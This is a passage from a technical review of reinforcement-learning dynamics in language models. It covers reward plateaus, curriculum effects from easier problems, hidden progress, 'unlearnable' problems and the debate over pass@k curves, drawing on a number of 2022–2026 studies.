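This depends on $p^2$ as before, so rare successes and all-or-nothing scoring can contribute to the same plateau. If $q$ starts at 50%, it has reached only 55% halfway through the training needed for the model to solve the full task 10% of the time. At that point, the model solves the full task about 0.25% of the time.

Recording partial scores during a pass-or-fail run can test this explanation without changing the reward. If the share of correct steps climbs steadily through the plateau, the model was making progress that the final score didn't show. If the share stays flat and then jumps along with full success, hidden progress on those steps can't explain the jump. Amplification would still be possible, because a complete correct method could have been spreading from a very low starting rate.

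The partial score has to measure steps that the solution needs. The share of tests passed in Manufactoria is a poor choice because badly flawed factories can score well on it. A more direct measurement is the probability the model assigns to a known correct solution, which researchers can calculate from its token probabilities without sampling. This probability is a lower bound on $p$, since other correct solutions may exist. If it rises a thousandfold during a plateau, the model was learning during that time.

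### What the two-answer model leaves out

A real model can give a huge number of wrong answers. With a pass-or-fail reward on a single problem, this matters surprisingly little. If every answer has its own score, the plain policy gradient gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2\Bigl[(1-p)^2 + \sum_i w_i^2\Bigr]$$

where $w_i$ is the probability of wrong answer $i$. The sum is largest when one wrong answer dominates and close to zero when the model spreads its errors over many. This can change the speed by a factor of two at most.

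Answers that earn a partial reward can do much more harm. In one simulation by Mei and colleagues, three answers earned 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model started by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. At first, the score of the second-best answer grew about four times as fast as that of the best one because the model chose it more often. Once the model chose the second-best answer most of the time, the best answer was rare and only slightly better than average, so the model needed more than 7,000 updates to escape. When the two better answers swapped starting probabilities, the model was close to the best solution after 100 updates. If a model is rewarded for each test its program passes, programs that are nearly correct could trap it in the same way, as could a habit that usually works, such as trying the key again.

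Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace this trap to answers that are even worse than the dominant one. These answers lower the average reward, so the dominant answer looks good by comparison and is reinforced. Mei and Osband's remedy gives less weight to updates from bad answers, especially surprising ones. They describe the resulting escape time as logarithmic in the initial odds against the best answer, but their bound also divides by the total probability of all answers other than the dominant one. With only two answers, that probability is $p_0$, so the bound still grows at least as fast as $1/p_0$. They also constructed an example in which the method gets stuck when different problems share parameters, as they do in a language model. However, the method beat the standard one in a small image-recognition test with shared parameters.

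Problems that require a chain of decisions can be even harder. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes multi-step problems on which softmax policy gradient takes exponentially long to make substantial progress. A language model makes a separate choice for every token, and analyses of attention suggest that its internal circuits may have to change before those choices improve.

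The equations also describe the average update, whereas real runs depend on luck. If a success occurs every 1,300 steps on average, the first may come after 100 steps in one run and only after 4,000 in another. Measured plateau lengths could also depend less steeply on $p_0$ than the equations predict, because developers usually train language models with AdamW. This optimizer rescales each update by the typical size of recent ones, so very small average updates need not produce equally small changes in the weights.

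## How gaps in difficulty produce plateaus

The growth equations mostly treat one problem at a time, but most training sets mix easy and hard problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues analyze mixtures of problems that differ only in their number of steps. If difficulty rises in small increments, the model progresses steadily to harder problems. If there is a large gap in difficulty, the model masters the easier problems, stalls for a long time, and then learns the harder ones quickly.

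### A task made of instructions

The task is to apply a list of instructions in order. Suppose a row of letters starts as ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two letters, move the last letter to the front, and swap the last two letters. The row becomes BAC, then CBA, then CAB. The model earns the reward if its final row is CAB, whatever it wrote before that. If it applies the second instruction before the first, it ends up with ABC and earns nothing.

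The model only has to learn which instruction comes next. Each instruction in the prompt and each step of the answer has a label. A secret code pairs step labels with instruction labels, so a step labelled 7 might always need the instruction labelled 2. The same code applies to every problem, regardless of the problem's length.

The model is a single-layer transformer. Its attention distributes a fixed total weight over the instructions, and a second part applies the instruction with the most weight to the current state. Huang and colleagues build the second part to apply any single instruction almost perfectly and then freeze it, so training changes only the attention.

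At first, the attention is even, so each of $L$ instructions gets a share of $1/L$. Training makes the model prefer the matching instruction by some factor $s$, which starts at 1. The share of the matching instruction is then

$$a = \frac{s}{s+L-1}$$

The same preference gives a smaller share in a longer problem, because more instructions compete for attention.

If there are $d$ possible states, the second part assigns a weight of about $d^{\,Ca}$ to the state that an instruction leads to, and about 1 to each unrelated state. The constant $C$ describes how strongly this part reacts to what the attention selects. For example, if $d = 1{,}000$, $C = 5$ and there are three instructions, each instruction has a share of $a = 1/3$, and the state it leads to has a weight of 100,000. The unrelated states have a combined weight of only about 1,000, so the model almost always applies one of the three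 instructions. It picks the right one a third of the time and gets all three steps right in 3.7% of attempts.

With ten instructions, each weight is only about 32, and the unrelated states together outweigh the instructions by three to one. The model takes the right step 2.4% of the time and gets all ten right about once in 15 quadrillion attempts. It still earns the reward about once in a thousand attempts, because it lands on the right final state by chance. It learns almost nothing from those successes, since nearly any sequence of steps could have come before them.

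### The critical horizon

Huang and colleagues prove that a reward for the final answer is enough to learn problems of up to $C$ steps, in a number of updates that grows as a power of $d$. For problems of more than $2C$ steps, the reward starts at about $1/d$, the level of pure guessing. As long as the attention stays nearly even, the gradient is at most about

$$\frac{1}{L_{\max}}\; d^{-cL}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest problem. Each additional step shrinks this limit by the same factor, so the gradient falls exponentially with the horizon. They have no result for lengths between $C$ and $2C$.

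Supervised training avoids this problem because it gives the model the correct current state and trains it to predict the next one. The model therefore gets a correction at every step, even those it would never have reached by itself. The proof covers horizons up to any fixed power of $\log d$, which is much larger than $C$ when $d$ is very large. But supervised training requires worked solutions, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

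The difference comes from how the reward depends on single steps. Let $\Delta$ be the chance of taking the right step minus the chance of picking any particular unrelated state, which is usually tiny. When the other instructions in the prompt have become unlikely choices, the average reward and its gradient with respect to the attention score are approximately

$$\text{reward} \approx \frac{1}{d} + \left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L, \qquad \text{gradient} \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

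The gradient is small when the model rarely completes the whole sequence, because of the factor $\Delta^L$, and when it rarely makes mistakes, because of the factor $1-\Delta$. Most learning from problems of a given length therefore happens between these two stages.

The hard part of the proof is accounting for wrong paths that end in the right state. The final state depends on all the chosen instructions together, so the chance of success is not simply the product of the chances at each step. Huang and colleagues use Fourier analysis on groups (sets of operations that can be combined and undone) to turn this probability into a product with one factor per step.

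### Relay or plateau

In a mixture, the shortest problems have $C$ steps, and each level's problems are $R$ times as long as the previous level's, up to $L_{\max}$. All levels are equally common. Huang and colleagues call the reward on a level visible when it reaches 1%, and the level mastered when the reward reaches 99%.

When $R$ is large, the wait between mastering one level and seeing visible reward on the next is

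$$T_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\; d^{\,C-1}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, with $\eta$ as the learning rate. Once the reward on the next level is visible, mastery takes at most about $(L_{\max}/\eta)\,L_{\text{next}}$ updates, where $L_{\text{next}}$ is that level's length. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $C = 5$, the wait contains a factor of a trillion, while the rise to mastery on a 100-step problem contains a factor of only 100. This is the plateau followed by a jump.

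When $R$ is moderate, the wait is at most about

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\; d^{\,\frac{CR}{C+R}-1}$$

With $C = 5$, the exponent of $d$ is 0.43 for $R = 2$, 1.5 for $R = 5$ and 3 for $R = 20$, compared with 4 in the plateau case. A smaller ratio means more levels, but the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the longest horizon, so many short waits still take much less time than one long wait. Huang and colleagues call this steady progress a relay.

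In the theorems, "large" means that the ratio $R$ grows without limit as $d$ does, and "moderate" means that $R$ stays below some constant. A single ratio, such as 7, could be either, so these definitions cannot be used to tell which ratios are large in practice.

### Progress on problems that already look solved

During the plateau, the model learns almost entirely from problems it has already mastered. At 99% reward on short problems, it still makes a few mistakes, and correcting them strengthens its preference for the matching instruction. The same preference will eventually make long problems solvable, but reward on them barely rises until $\Delta$ is high enough for the model to get whole sequences right.

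The longer problems take over when their own gradient catches up with that of the shorter ones, which happens roughly when

$$(\Delta_{\text{long}})^{L_{\text{long}}} \approx 1-\Delta_{\text{short}}$$

The table shows this calculation for the example with $d = 1{,}000$ and $C = 5$. The short problems have five steps in both columns.

| At the moment of takeover | Long problems have 10 steps | Long problems have 100 steps |
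|---|---|---|
| Preference for the matching instruction ($s$) | 2.4 | 31 |
| Attention on it in short problems | 38% | 89% |
| Success on short problems | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| Chance of a mistake per step in short problems | 0.4% | 5 in 100 billion |
| Chance of getting every step right in long problems | 0.4% | 5 in 100 billion |

With the small gap, the short problems still provide a useful gradient when the long ones take over, but with the large gap, that gradient first has to shrink by a further factor of tens of millions. A plot of the rewards would barely change while it shrinks. The short problems would go from 98% to 100%, and the 100-step problems would stay at the guessing rate.

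These calculations use exact gradients, and a real run, which estimates gradients from sampled rollouts, could not follow them this far. At 5 mistakes in 100 billion steps, the model fails a five-step problem about once in four billion attempts. In practice, every rollout in a group on a short problem would succeed, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. It would learn nothing useful from the long problems either. In a real run, a large enough gap could therefore stop learning altogether, whereas the theory predicts a long plateau followed by a jump.

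### Hidden progress in supervised learning

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) had already found hidden progress behind sudden jumps in supervised learning. They trained networks to predict whether a few chosen bits in a random string contained an odd or even number of ones. In one version, 3 of 50 bits mattered, and the network had to learn which ones. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose rapidly.

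The network does not seem to have found the right three bits by trying combinations at random. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million training runs on small versions of the task. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's initial weights, and much less on which examples it saw. A wider random search would test more combinations at once, but very wide networks gained little speed.

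Their explanation is that the gradient is slightly different for the bits that matter from the first update onward, and that training amplifies this difference long before it affects the answers. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the accuracy was flat. They also proved, for a simplified network, that if at least three bits matter and the string is long, the error is at least 49% for nearly all the training time before accuracy becomes perfect.

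In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed the internal workings of a network that showed grokking in the original sense. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs of numbers, and its test accuracy jumped after about 10,000 passes through the data. They found that the trained network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation, using only five frequencies.

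Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the circular method was present in earlier versions of the network. One test kept only the five frequencies, and another removed them. Both showed steady change before the jump. The network first memorised its examples, then built the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in a third phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

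Researchers can make these measurements only once they have the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that researchers usually work out the final mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Someone watching a flat curve mid-run therefore does not yet know what to measure.

In both supervised experiments, the network was given the correct answer to every training example, so it could make progress by training on the task it was still failing. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the progress comes from the easier problems. Without them, the gradient on a long problem is exponentially small, and the network makes hardly any hidden progress.

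### Tests on synthetic problems and multiplication

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small version of the model, with 96 states arranged in a circle. When they trained it on problems of a single length, it learned five-step problems almost perfectly, but its reward stayed nearly flat on 15-step and 45-step problems. When they trained it on all three lengths together ($R = 3$), it learned the shorter problems first and then the longer ones. When they used only 5-step and 35-step problems ($R = 7$), it learned the short ones, but its reward on the long ones stayed near zero until the run ended.

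This last run shows a plateau but no jump, so it confirms only half of the prediction. The published curves for the mixed runs also show reward but not attention, so they don't measure the hidden progress.

The circle also breaks the proof's assumption that the order of instructions matters, since moves around a circle give the same result in any order. Huang and colleagues consider the effect mild at these lengths, but it may not be mild at the start of training. A model that picks among five instructions at random uses each of them once in 3.8% of attempts, and only one in 120 of those attempts has the right order. Most early rewards could therefore have come from attempts with the wrong order. In the five-step runs, the attention did end up on the right instructions, so the trained model was not relying on wrong orders.

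They then trained two Qwen models to multiply pairs of whole numbers with the same number of digits, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and a reward only for an exact answer. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reached over 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. Its accuracy stayed at zero for the whole run when it trained only on five-digit numbers. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers in separate runs, and some of this skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits.

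For the mixed runs, they compared small and large gaps:

| Model | Digits in the small-gap mixture | Digits in the large-gap mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With small gaps, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the next shorter one had improved, and the model made some progress even on the longest. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length stayed flat for a long time, and accuracy on the longest was still zero at the end of training.

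The smaller model provides the better comparison because both of its mixtures go up to nine digits. It did better on nine-digit problems with the small-gap mixture, even though they made up only a seventh of that mixture and a third of the large-gap one. For the larger model, the large-gap mixture also contained much harder problems. Multiplying two 18-digit numbers by hand takes 324 single-digit multiplications, compared with 100 for two ten-digit numbers. The model might have failed at 18 digits even if the mixture had included every length in between.

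The evaluations ran every 25 steps on 200 problems per length. The model always chose its most probable next token, so these evaluations would miss rare correct answers during training.

These plateaus also differ from the one on HAS. In the theory, the model stalls after mastering an easier level, so its average reward over the whole mixture is well above zero. With two equally common levels, the average would be about 50%, much like in the stalled star-graph runs. On HAS, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test during the plateau, so the model could not have mastered any sizeable group of easier puzzles. The partial-credit warm-up may have played a role similar to that of an easier level, but the theory does not cover partial credit.

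### Other proofs about learning from final answers

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task that models often get right from the start. The model receives the connections of two separate chains in scrambled order and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Only two answers are possible, so guessing between them earns the reward half the time.

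A simple one-layer transformer provably learns to follow a chain step by step if a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end. For a given error per step, the training time grows only as the square of the chain's length, and the skill carries over to every starting point. If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

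Training on the long problems fails here even though the model earns plenty of rewards. An untrained model switches between the chains so often that its final answer is practically a coin flip, whatever its first steps were, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. Training can therefore stall even when successes are common, and counting rewards would not reveal the problem.

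The theorem also allows a wide gap, since its training problems are either very easy or very hard. This is consistent with the plateau result because, in both theories, easy problems reduce the waiting time from exponential to polynomial in the problem's size, and the size of the gap can still determine how long the wait is within that limit.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 52.9% on the hardest level after training on that level alone, and 96.2% after training on all 15 levels. Training on only the ten easiest levels still brought it to 91.6% on the hardest level. Training on only very easy problems did not work. The experiment shows that easy problems help, but not that learning is impossible without them, since the model reached 52.9% by training on the hardest level alone.

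A planned curriculum can save even more. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, analysed a model that must choose the right one of about $d$ items at each of $k$ steps. They compared direct training with two curricula, one that lengthens the problems gradually and one that starts from a nearly complete solution and provides less of it each time. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

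$$\text{direct: at least } d^{\,2k+2}, \qquad \text{curriculum: at most } (k+1)\,d^2$$

In a simulation with eight bits, three of which mattered, both curricula succeeded with 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, in the proof, direct training makes a single large update and a curriculum makes one per stage. The curricula also use checks on intermediate results or part of the correct solution, and a reward for the final answer provides neither.

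The parity experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues shows no plateau. Their model already worked through the bits correctly in a quarter of its attempts. Their proof covers a version in which each round of training uses only the model's own correct answers. Worked answers are always correct and short guesses are correct half the time, so the odds of a worked answer double with every round. A model that starts at one worked answer in a thousand would reach half after about ten rounds, provided each round samples enough attempts to include some worked answers. The model already has the complete method and only has to use it more often, so there is no gap between difficulty levels to cross.

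### What the proofs take for granted

Huang and colleagues' theory simplifies a great deal. The model is given the number of steps, and each step comes with a label that identifies the right instruction, whereas a language model has to decide how to break up a problem and when to stop. All the problems also share one code, so what the model learns from short problems helps with long ones. The earlier experiments with unrelated easy problems show that learning from easy problems does not always help with hard ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems can differ from easy ones in more than length, and that their theory leaves out planning and search.

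The predicted waiting times also apply only to plain gradient updates. Huang and colleagues used Adam instead in the multiplication runs, so the waits there may depend less steeply on the size of the gap.

The most important assumption is that the model can already perform each individual step. Bu and colleagues also assume this, and keep the single-step skills fixed during training. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume less, but their model must already be more likely to move forward along a chain than backward before training starts. These proofs explain how a model can learn to combine known steps into sequences it would almost never have sampled, but not how it could learn a step it always gets wrong. The base model's faulty rule for mismatches in the HAS puzzles may be an example. If the model never used the right rule, easier problems could help only by teaching it that rule.

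## Hard problems inside ordinary training runs

In most of the synthetic tasks, one method solves every problem, so a model that finds it can improve on all of them at once. Ordinary training runs use thousands of mathematics or programming problems that have much less in common. At the start, the model solves some almost every time, some occasionally and some never. A jump in such a run may involve a single problem, so researchers have to track each problem separately to see it.

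### Timing the first success

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that come shortly before a model first solves a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for ten steps, using the same 1,024 problems and eight rollouts per problem at each step. For each problem, they recorded the time to first positive, the first step at which an evaluation contains a correct rollout. They then returned to the step where the most problems went from unsolved to solved and compared two continuations that differed only in the random sampling of rollouts.

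The model produced a correct rollout soon afterwards for some of the unsolved problems but not others. The failed rollouts in both groups had all earned the same reward, but they differed in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Failed rollouts on problems the model was about to solve had higher entropy near the beginning of the answer. This difference disappeared later in the answer.

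Zhu and colleagues express this as one number. They convert the entropy $H$ at each token into an effective number of choices, $e^H$, then divide the average over the first fifth of the answer by the average over the whole answer. An answer that averages 1.8 effective choices in its first fifth and 1.5 overall scores 1.2.

A similar ratio was only modestly able to predict which programming problems a Qwen3-4B model would solve at the next step. Given one problem that the model solved and one that it didn't, the ratio ranked the solved one higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even 61% may be too high, because the researchers compared three definitions of "early" on the same data and used the one that separated the problems best.

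The entropy pattern also doesn't show what causes a first success. Suppose the model already solves problem A in 1% of its attempts and problem B in none. Problem A is more likely to produce a success soon, whatever training does. If the model also switches between several approaches to problem A, its early entropy there will be higher. Entropy will then appear to predict a breakthrough on a problem the model could already sometimes solve.

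Zhu and colleagues used the signal to build NAPO, a method that lets GRPO learn from groups that contain only failures. Each failure in such a group gets a negative advantage between 0 and −1, and the one with the highest ratio gets −1. They reason that the most promising failures should be punished hardest because the model had plausible alternatives there, so pushing it away from the failed choice can move probability to a better one, while a confident failure would hardly change.

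With 256 attempts per problem, NAPO solved 80.0% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 70.0% for GRPO. On AIME 2025, the figures were 53.3% and 46.7%. Each exam has 30 problems, so NAPO solved three more problems than GRPO in 2024 and two more in 2025. At 256 attempts, the base model beat GRPO on three of the four test sets and NAPO on two. With a Llama model, NAPO scored 13.3% on AIME 2025, below GRPO's 20.0%.

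Grading the failures seemed to matter, since a control that gave every failure the same advantage of −0.1 scored 17.5 points below NAPO on AIME 2024 at 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues repeated the evaluation four times but not the training, so they can't say how much the gap would vary between training runs.

### How chance moves problems across the line

Zhu and colleagues write that hard problems stagnate for many steps and then change abruptly from unsolved to solved. Their counts don't support this description very well, because nearly as many problems went from solved to unsolved as the other way. They called a problem solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. In the first continuation, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the second, the averages were about 118 and 103.

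They regard the first continuation as better because more problems went from unsolved to solved. But its net gain was only 4 problems, compared with 15 for the second. Their average time to first success covers only the first three steps of each continuation, so it can't measure a long plateau.

Chance alone can produce crossings like these. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and training changes nothing, it will fail every attempt in 53% of 64-attempt tests and succeed at least once in the other 47%. Two tests in a row will therefore show a change from unsolved to solved 25% of the time (0.53 × 0.47). The opposite change is equally likely. If 480 of the 1,024 problems were like this, about 120 would cross in each direction without any learning or forgetting.

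| Unchanged success probability | Chance of no success in 64 attempts | Chance of an apparent gain | Chance of an apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 73% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 53% | 25% | 25% |
| 3% | 14% | 12% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Chance produces as many gains as losses on average, whatever the mix of problems, so it could explain the 120 gains and 116 losses. Real learning on some problems, offset by real forgetting on others, could also explain them. A yes-or-no label can't distinguish the two cases, because a problem that goes from 0 correct rollouts to 1 counts the same as one that goes from 0 to 60. The label also makes every change look like a jump, even if the success probability barely moved.

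It is harder to explain by chance the results on Math-Beyond, which tests whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The first continuation gained 12 problems and lost about 5. But these numbers are small, and the second continuation gained only about 8 and also lost about 5.

### Problems that earn rewards and never improve

The growth equations predict that a problem with a small but real success probability will improve slowly at first and then quickly. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems that did not. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on answers that a program can check.)

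The researchers called a problem hard if the model initially solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts. They called a hard problem "unlearnable" if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time once validation accuracy had levelled off. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted only problems that met the definition in all three runs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 26% improved in every run. For two models with three billion parameters, the unlearnable shares were 22% and 17%.

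To test whether scarce successes explained the difference between learnable and unlearnable problems, Chen, He and Zhao fixed the number of successes. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem and trained on eight, exactly one of them correct, reusing an earlier success if the new rollouts contained none. The model still improved on the learnable problems, though more slowly than before, and remained far behind on the unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 rollouts didn't help, and neither did removing the penalty for drift or loosening the limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. The small model even failed to learn these problems from correct answers written by a larger one.

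Chen, He and Zhao then averaged the gradient over each problem's correct rollouts and measured how closely its direction matched the gradients of other problems. Easy problems had gradients that pointed in very similar directions. The gradients of unlearnable problems matched neither those of the other groups nor each other, so training on the rest of the collection did little to help the model solve these problems.

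Rewording a problem or changing its numbers didn't help much. In one unlearnable problem, the task is to find the positive integer $x$ for which $x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3)+1 = 379^2$. A variant with a different number on the right needs the same method, yet the reported gradient similarity for this case was only 0.30, where 1 means the same direction. The model also learned to solve smaller parts of the unlearnable problems but made little progress on the full ones. Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model's representations of these problems are flawed and that reinforcement learning has trouble repairing them.

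Rollouts that reached the correct answer often contained poor reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It treated the region as a square, gave it corners with negative coordinates although the problem rules those out, and multiplied its area by an eighth without justification. Its answer, 32, was correct and would have earned the full reward. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers and rated it much lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

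Such a rollout earns a reward for GRPO to reinforce but contains no method worth repeating, so its group would not count as successful in the sense that predicted take-off in the key-and-hammer game. The model can therefore earn rewards on a problem repeatedly and still produce hardly any successful groups. Luck may not be the whole explanation, since the larger model's correct answers didn't help either. But the researchers had also selected those by their final answers, so some of them may have been lucky too.

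Whether a problem counts as "unlearnable" also depends on when training stops. Chen, He and Zhao mention in a footnote that when they trained for longer, the reward on some of these problems rose sharply while validation accuracy fell. The model most likely memorised the answers. A sudden rise in training reward on a few problems is therefore poor evidence of a useful skill unless performance on other problems holds up.

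Additional training before reinforcement learning may help models learn to solve hard problems. Llama models trained on 20 billion more tokens, mostly to prepare them for reasoning tasks, had more similar gradients on hard problems. But the researchers measured only these models' gradients, so it is unclear whether the models would then have learned to solve the problems through reinforcement learning.

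### The dispute over many attempts

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning can make unsolved problems solvable goes back to the finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that trained models do better with one attempt per problem, but base models catch up or overtake them with enough attempts. An invented pair of problems shows how the two pass@$k$ curves can cross. Training makes the first problem much easier for the model and the second much harder:

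| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability on the first problem | 40% | 90% |
| Success probability on the second problem | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 20.5% | 45.1% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

On a single problem, the two pass@$k$ curves can't cross, because a higher success probability gives a higher pass@$k$ at every $k$. A crossing in the average therefore means the model got better at some problems and worse at others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) extends this reasoning to bound how many times the curves can cross. Even when they cross, a few problems may have gone from a near-zero success probability to solvable, since larger losses on other problems could outweigh those gains.

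Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, argued on theoretical grounds that training stays within the base model's support, the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. The model learns from its own rollouts, so it can't reinforce an answer that it never produces. Since no text has a probability of exactly zero, the claim sets a meaningful limit only if answers below some small probability count as outside the support. Training can still raise an answer above that cut-off, because reinforcing other answers changes the same weights. This happened in the key-and-hammer game, with a rule on which one model had never tried switching tools.

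Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result in *ProRL*, where prolonged training brought progress on tasks that the base model had failed, especially unfamiliar synthetic puzzles. Yue and colleagues' best-known results come from mathematics, which base models have usually practiced a great deal, so the two groups tested rather different things.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on six kinds of task and found evidence that familiarity with a task matters. Performance on mathematics, programming and science improved even when the model trained on a different kind of task, which suggests that the models already had the skills. Performance on logic puzzles, program simulation and questions about tables improved only when the model trained on the same kind of task. On Zebra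 puzzles, in which a set of clues determines who lives in which house, the trained models solved problems that the base models still could not. They also found that the comparison between trained and base models depends on model size and on sampling settings such as temperature, so a base model's advantage at large $k$ may disappear under different settings.

*AuXSpec* (2026) is a clear recent exception to the crossing pattern. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. The trained model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts up to 256. Of 300 test problems, 33 were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. Chance alone would have made these two counts similar, so most of the gain must be real. It could still be amplification, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may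 have a success probability of up to about 1.2%.

### Gains and losses on individual problems

Several replies from 2026 examine the individual problems behind the averages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model's capacity has grown if problems it could not solve become solvable with the same large number of attempts. By this test alone, running the evaluation twice would also appear to expand a model's capacity, because some problems always go from unsolved to solved by chance.

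In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked previously unsolved problems that a model came to solve during training, and checked how many of these changes could be due to chance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems and tested it on others. The base model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 test problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once.

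Suppose that the model gets $c$ correct answers in the later test of $K$ attempts and none in the first. If its success probability has not changed, the chance that all $c$ would fall in the later test is

$$P(c) = \binom{K}{c}\Big/\binom{2K}{c}$$

For $K = 256$, this is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had only one correct answer and three had at least five. Some of the gains are probably real, since 11 of the 265 problems reached five or more correct answers at one of the six checkpoints. But with so many problems and checkpoints, a convincing case could also arise by chance.

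The evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains. By the end of training, 38 of the 265 problems counted as solved, while the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. If the changes were due only to chance, gains backed by at least five correct answers should be about as common as losses of problems that the base model had solved at least five times, but there were 3 such gains and 32 such losses.

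Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame these losses on overtraining. If one of a problem's eight rollouts succeeds, its estimated success probability is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a correct answer. More training on that problem can make single attempts more reliable, but it can't noticeably improve pass@256, and it can make the model lose rarer solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

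They also trained a version that updated only on problems with no success in the current group. It gave every failure a negative reward, so it could push the model away from failed answers without a correct one to copy. Its pass@256 on the two harder sets rose above the base model's. So a different reward can make use of failed groups, but the improvement may come from more varied answers rather than a new skill. Many of the problems were also easier than a failed group suggests, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

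Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on either the easy or the hard part of a mathematics collection, after removing problems that remained unsolved in an earlier run. The base model's pass@128 on OlympiadBench was 68.8%. It rose to 69.9% after training on the hard part, but fell to 66.4% after training on the easy part and to 67.9% after training on everything.

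When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-problem run from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on the problems the base model had failed. Training on the full collection did not produce the same steady rise. Problems chosen because they scored zero can only stay at zero or improve when retested, so a small rise would mean little by itself. Comparing the two runs is more informative because this selection effect applies to both.

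The researchers attribute the slow progress on hard problems to primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what the model learned first. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, they made some digits rare in the initial training and then used GRPO to teach the network to recognise them. The rarer those digits had been, the longer the network took to learn them. This is consistent with the wait that the growth equations predict when successes are rare, although the researchers attribute the delay to rigid internal features.

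### How an average hides a jump

A sudden jump on one problem barely changes the average success rate over a large, mixed collection. If one problem in 1,000 goes from never solved to always solved, the average rises by 0.1 percentage points. With 1,024 problems, eight rollouts each and an average success rate of 40%, sampling noise alone can easily move the average by half a point from one step to the next. Ten problems with such jumps would raise the average by only one point over the whole run, and losses on other problems could cancel that gain.

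*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved and the trained model lost, alongside the final score. The number of problems that only the trained model solved would be just as useful for finding jumps, as long as it is reported with the number of correct rollouts for each of those problems.

Training records are usually too sparse to show how the success rate on a single problem changes. In the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the model saw each problem about 20 times, with eight rollouts per visit. A jump that took less than one pass through the problems would fall between two visits, and a gradual rise from 1% to 10% would appear as a scattering of zeros and ones. Testing 100 selected problems with 256 rollouts each would show the rise much more clearly. Each test would take 25,600 rollouts, about as many as three training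 steps of that run.

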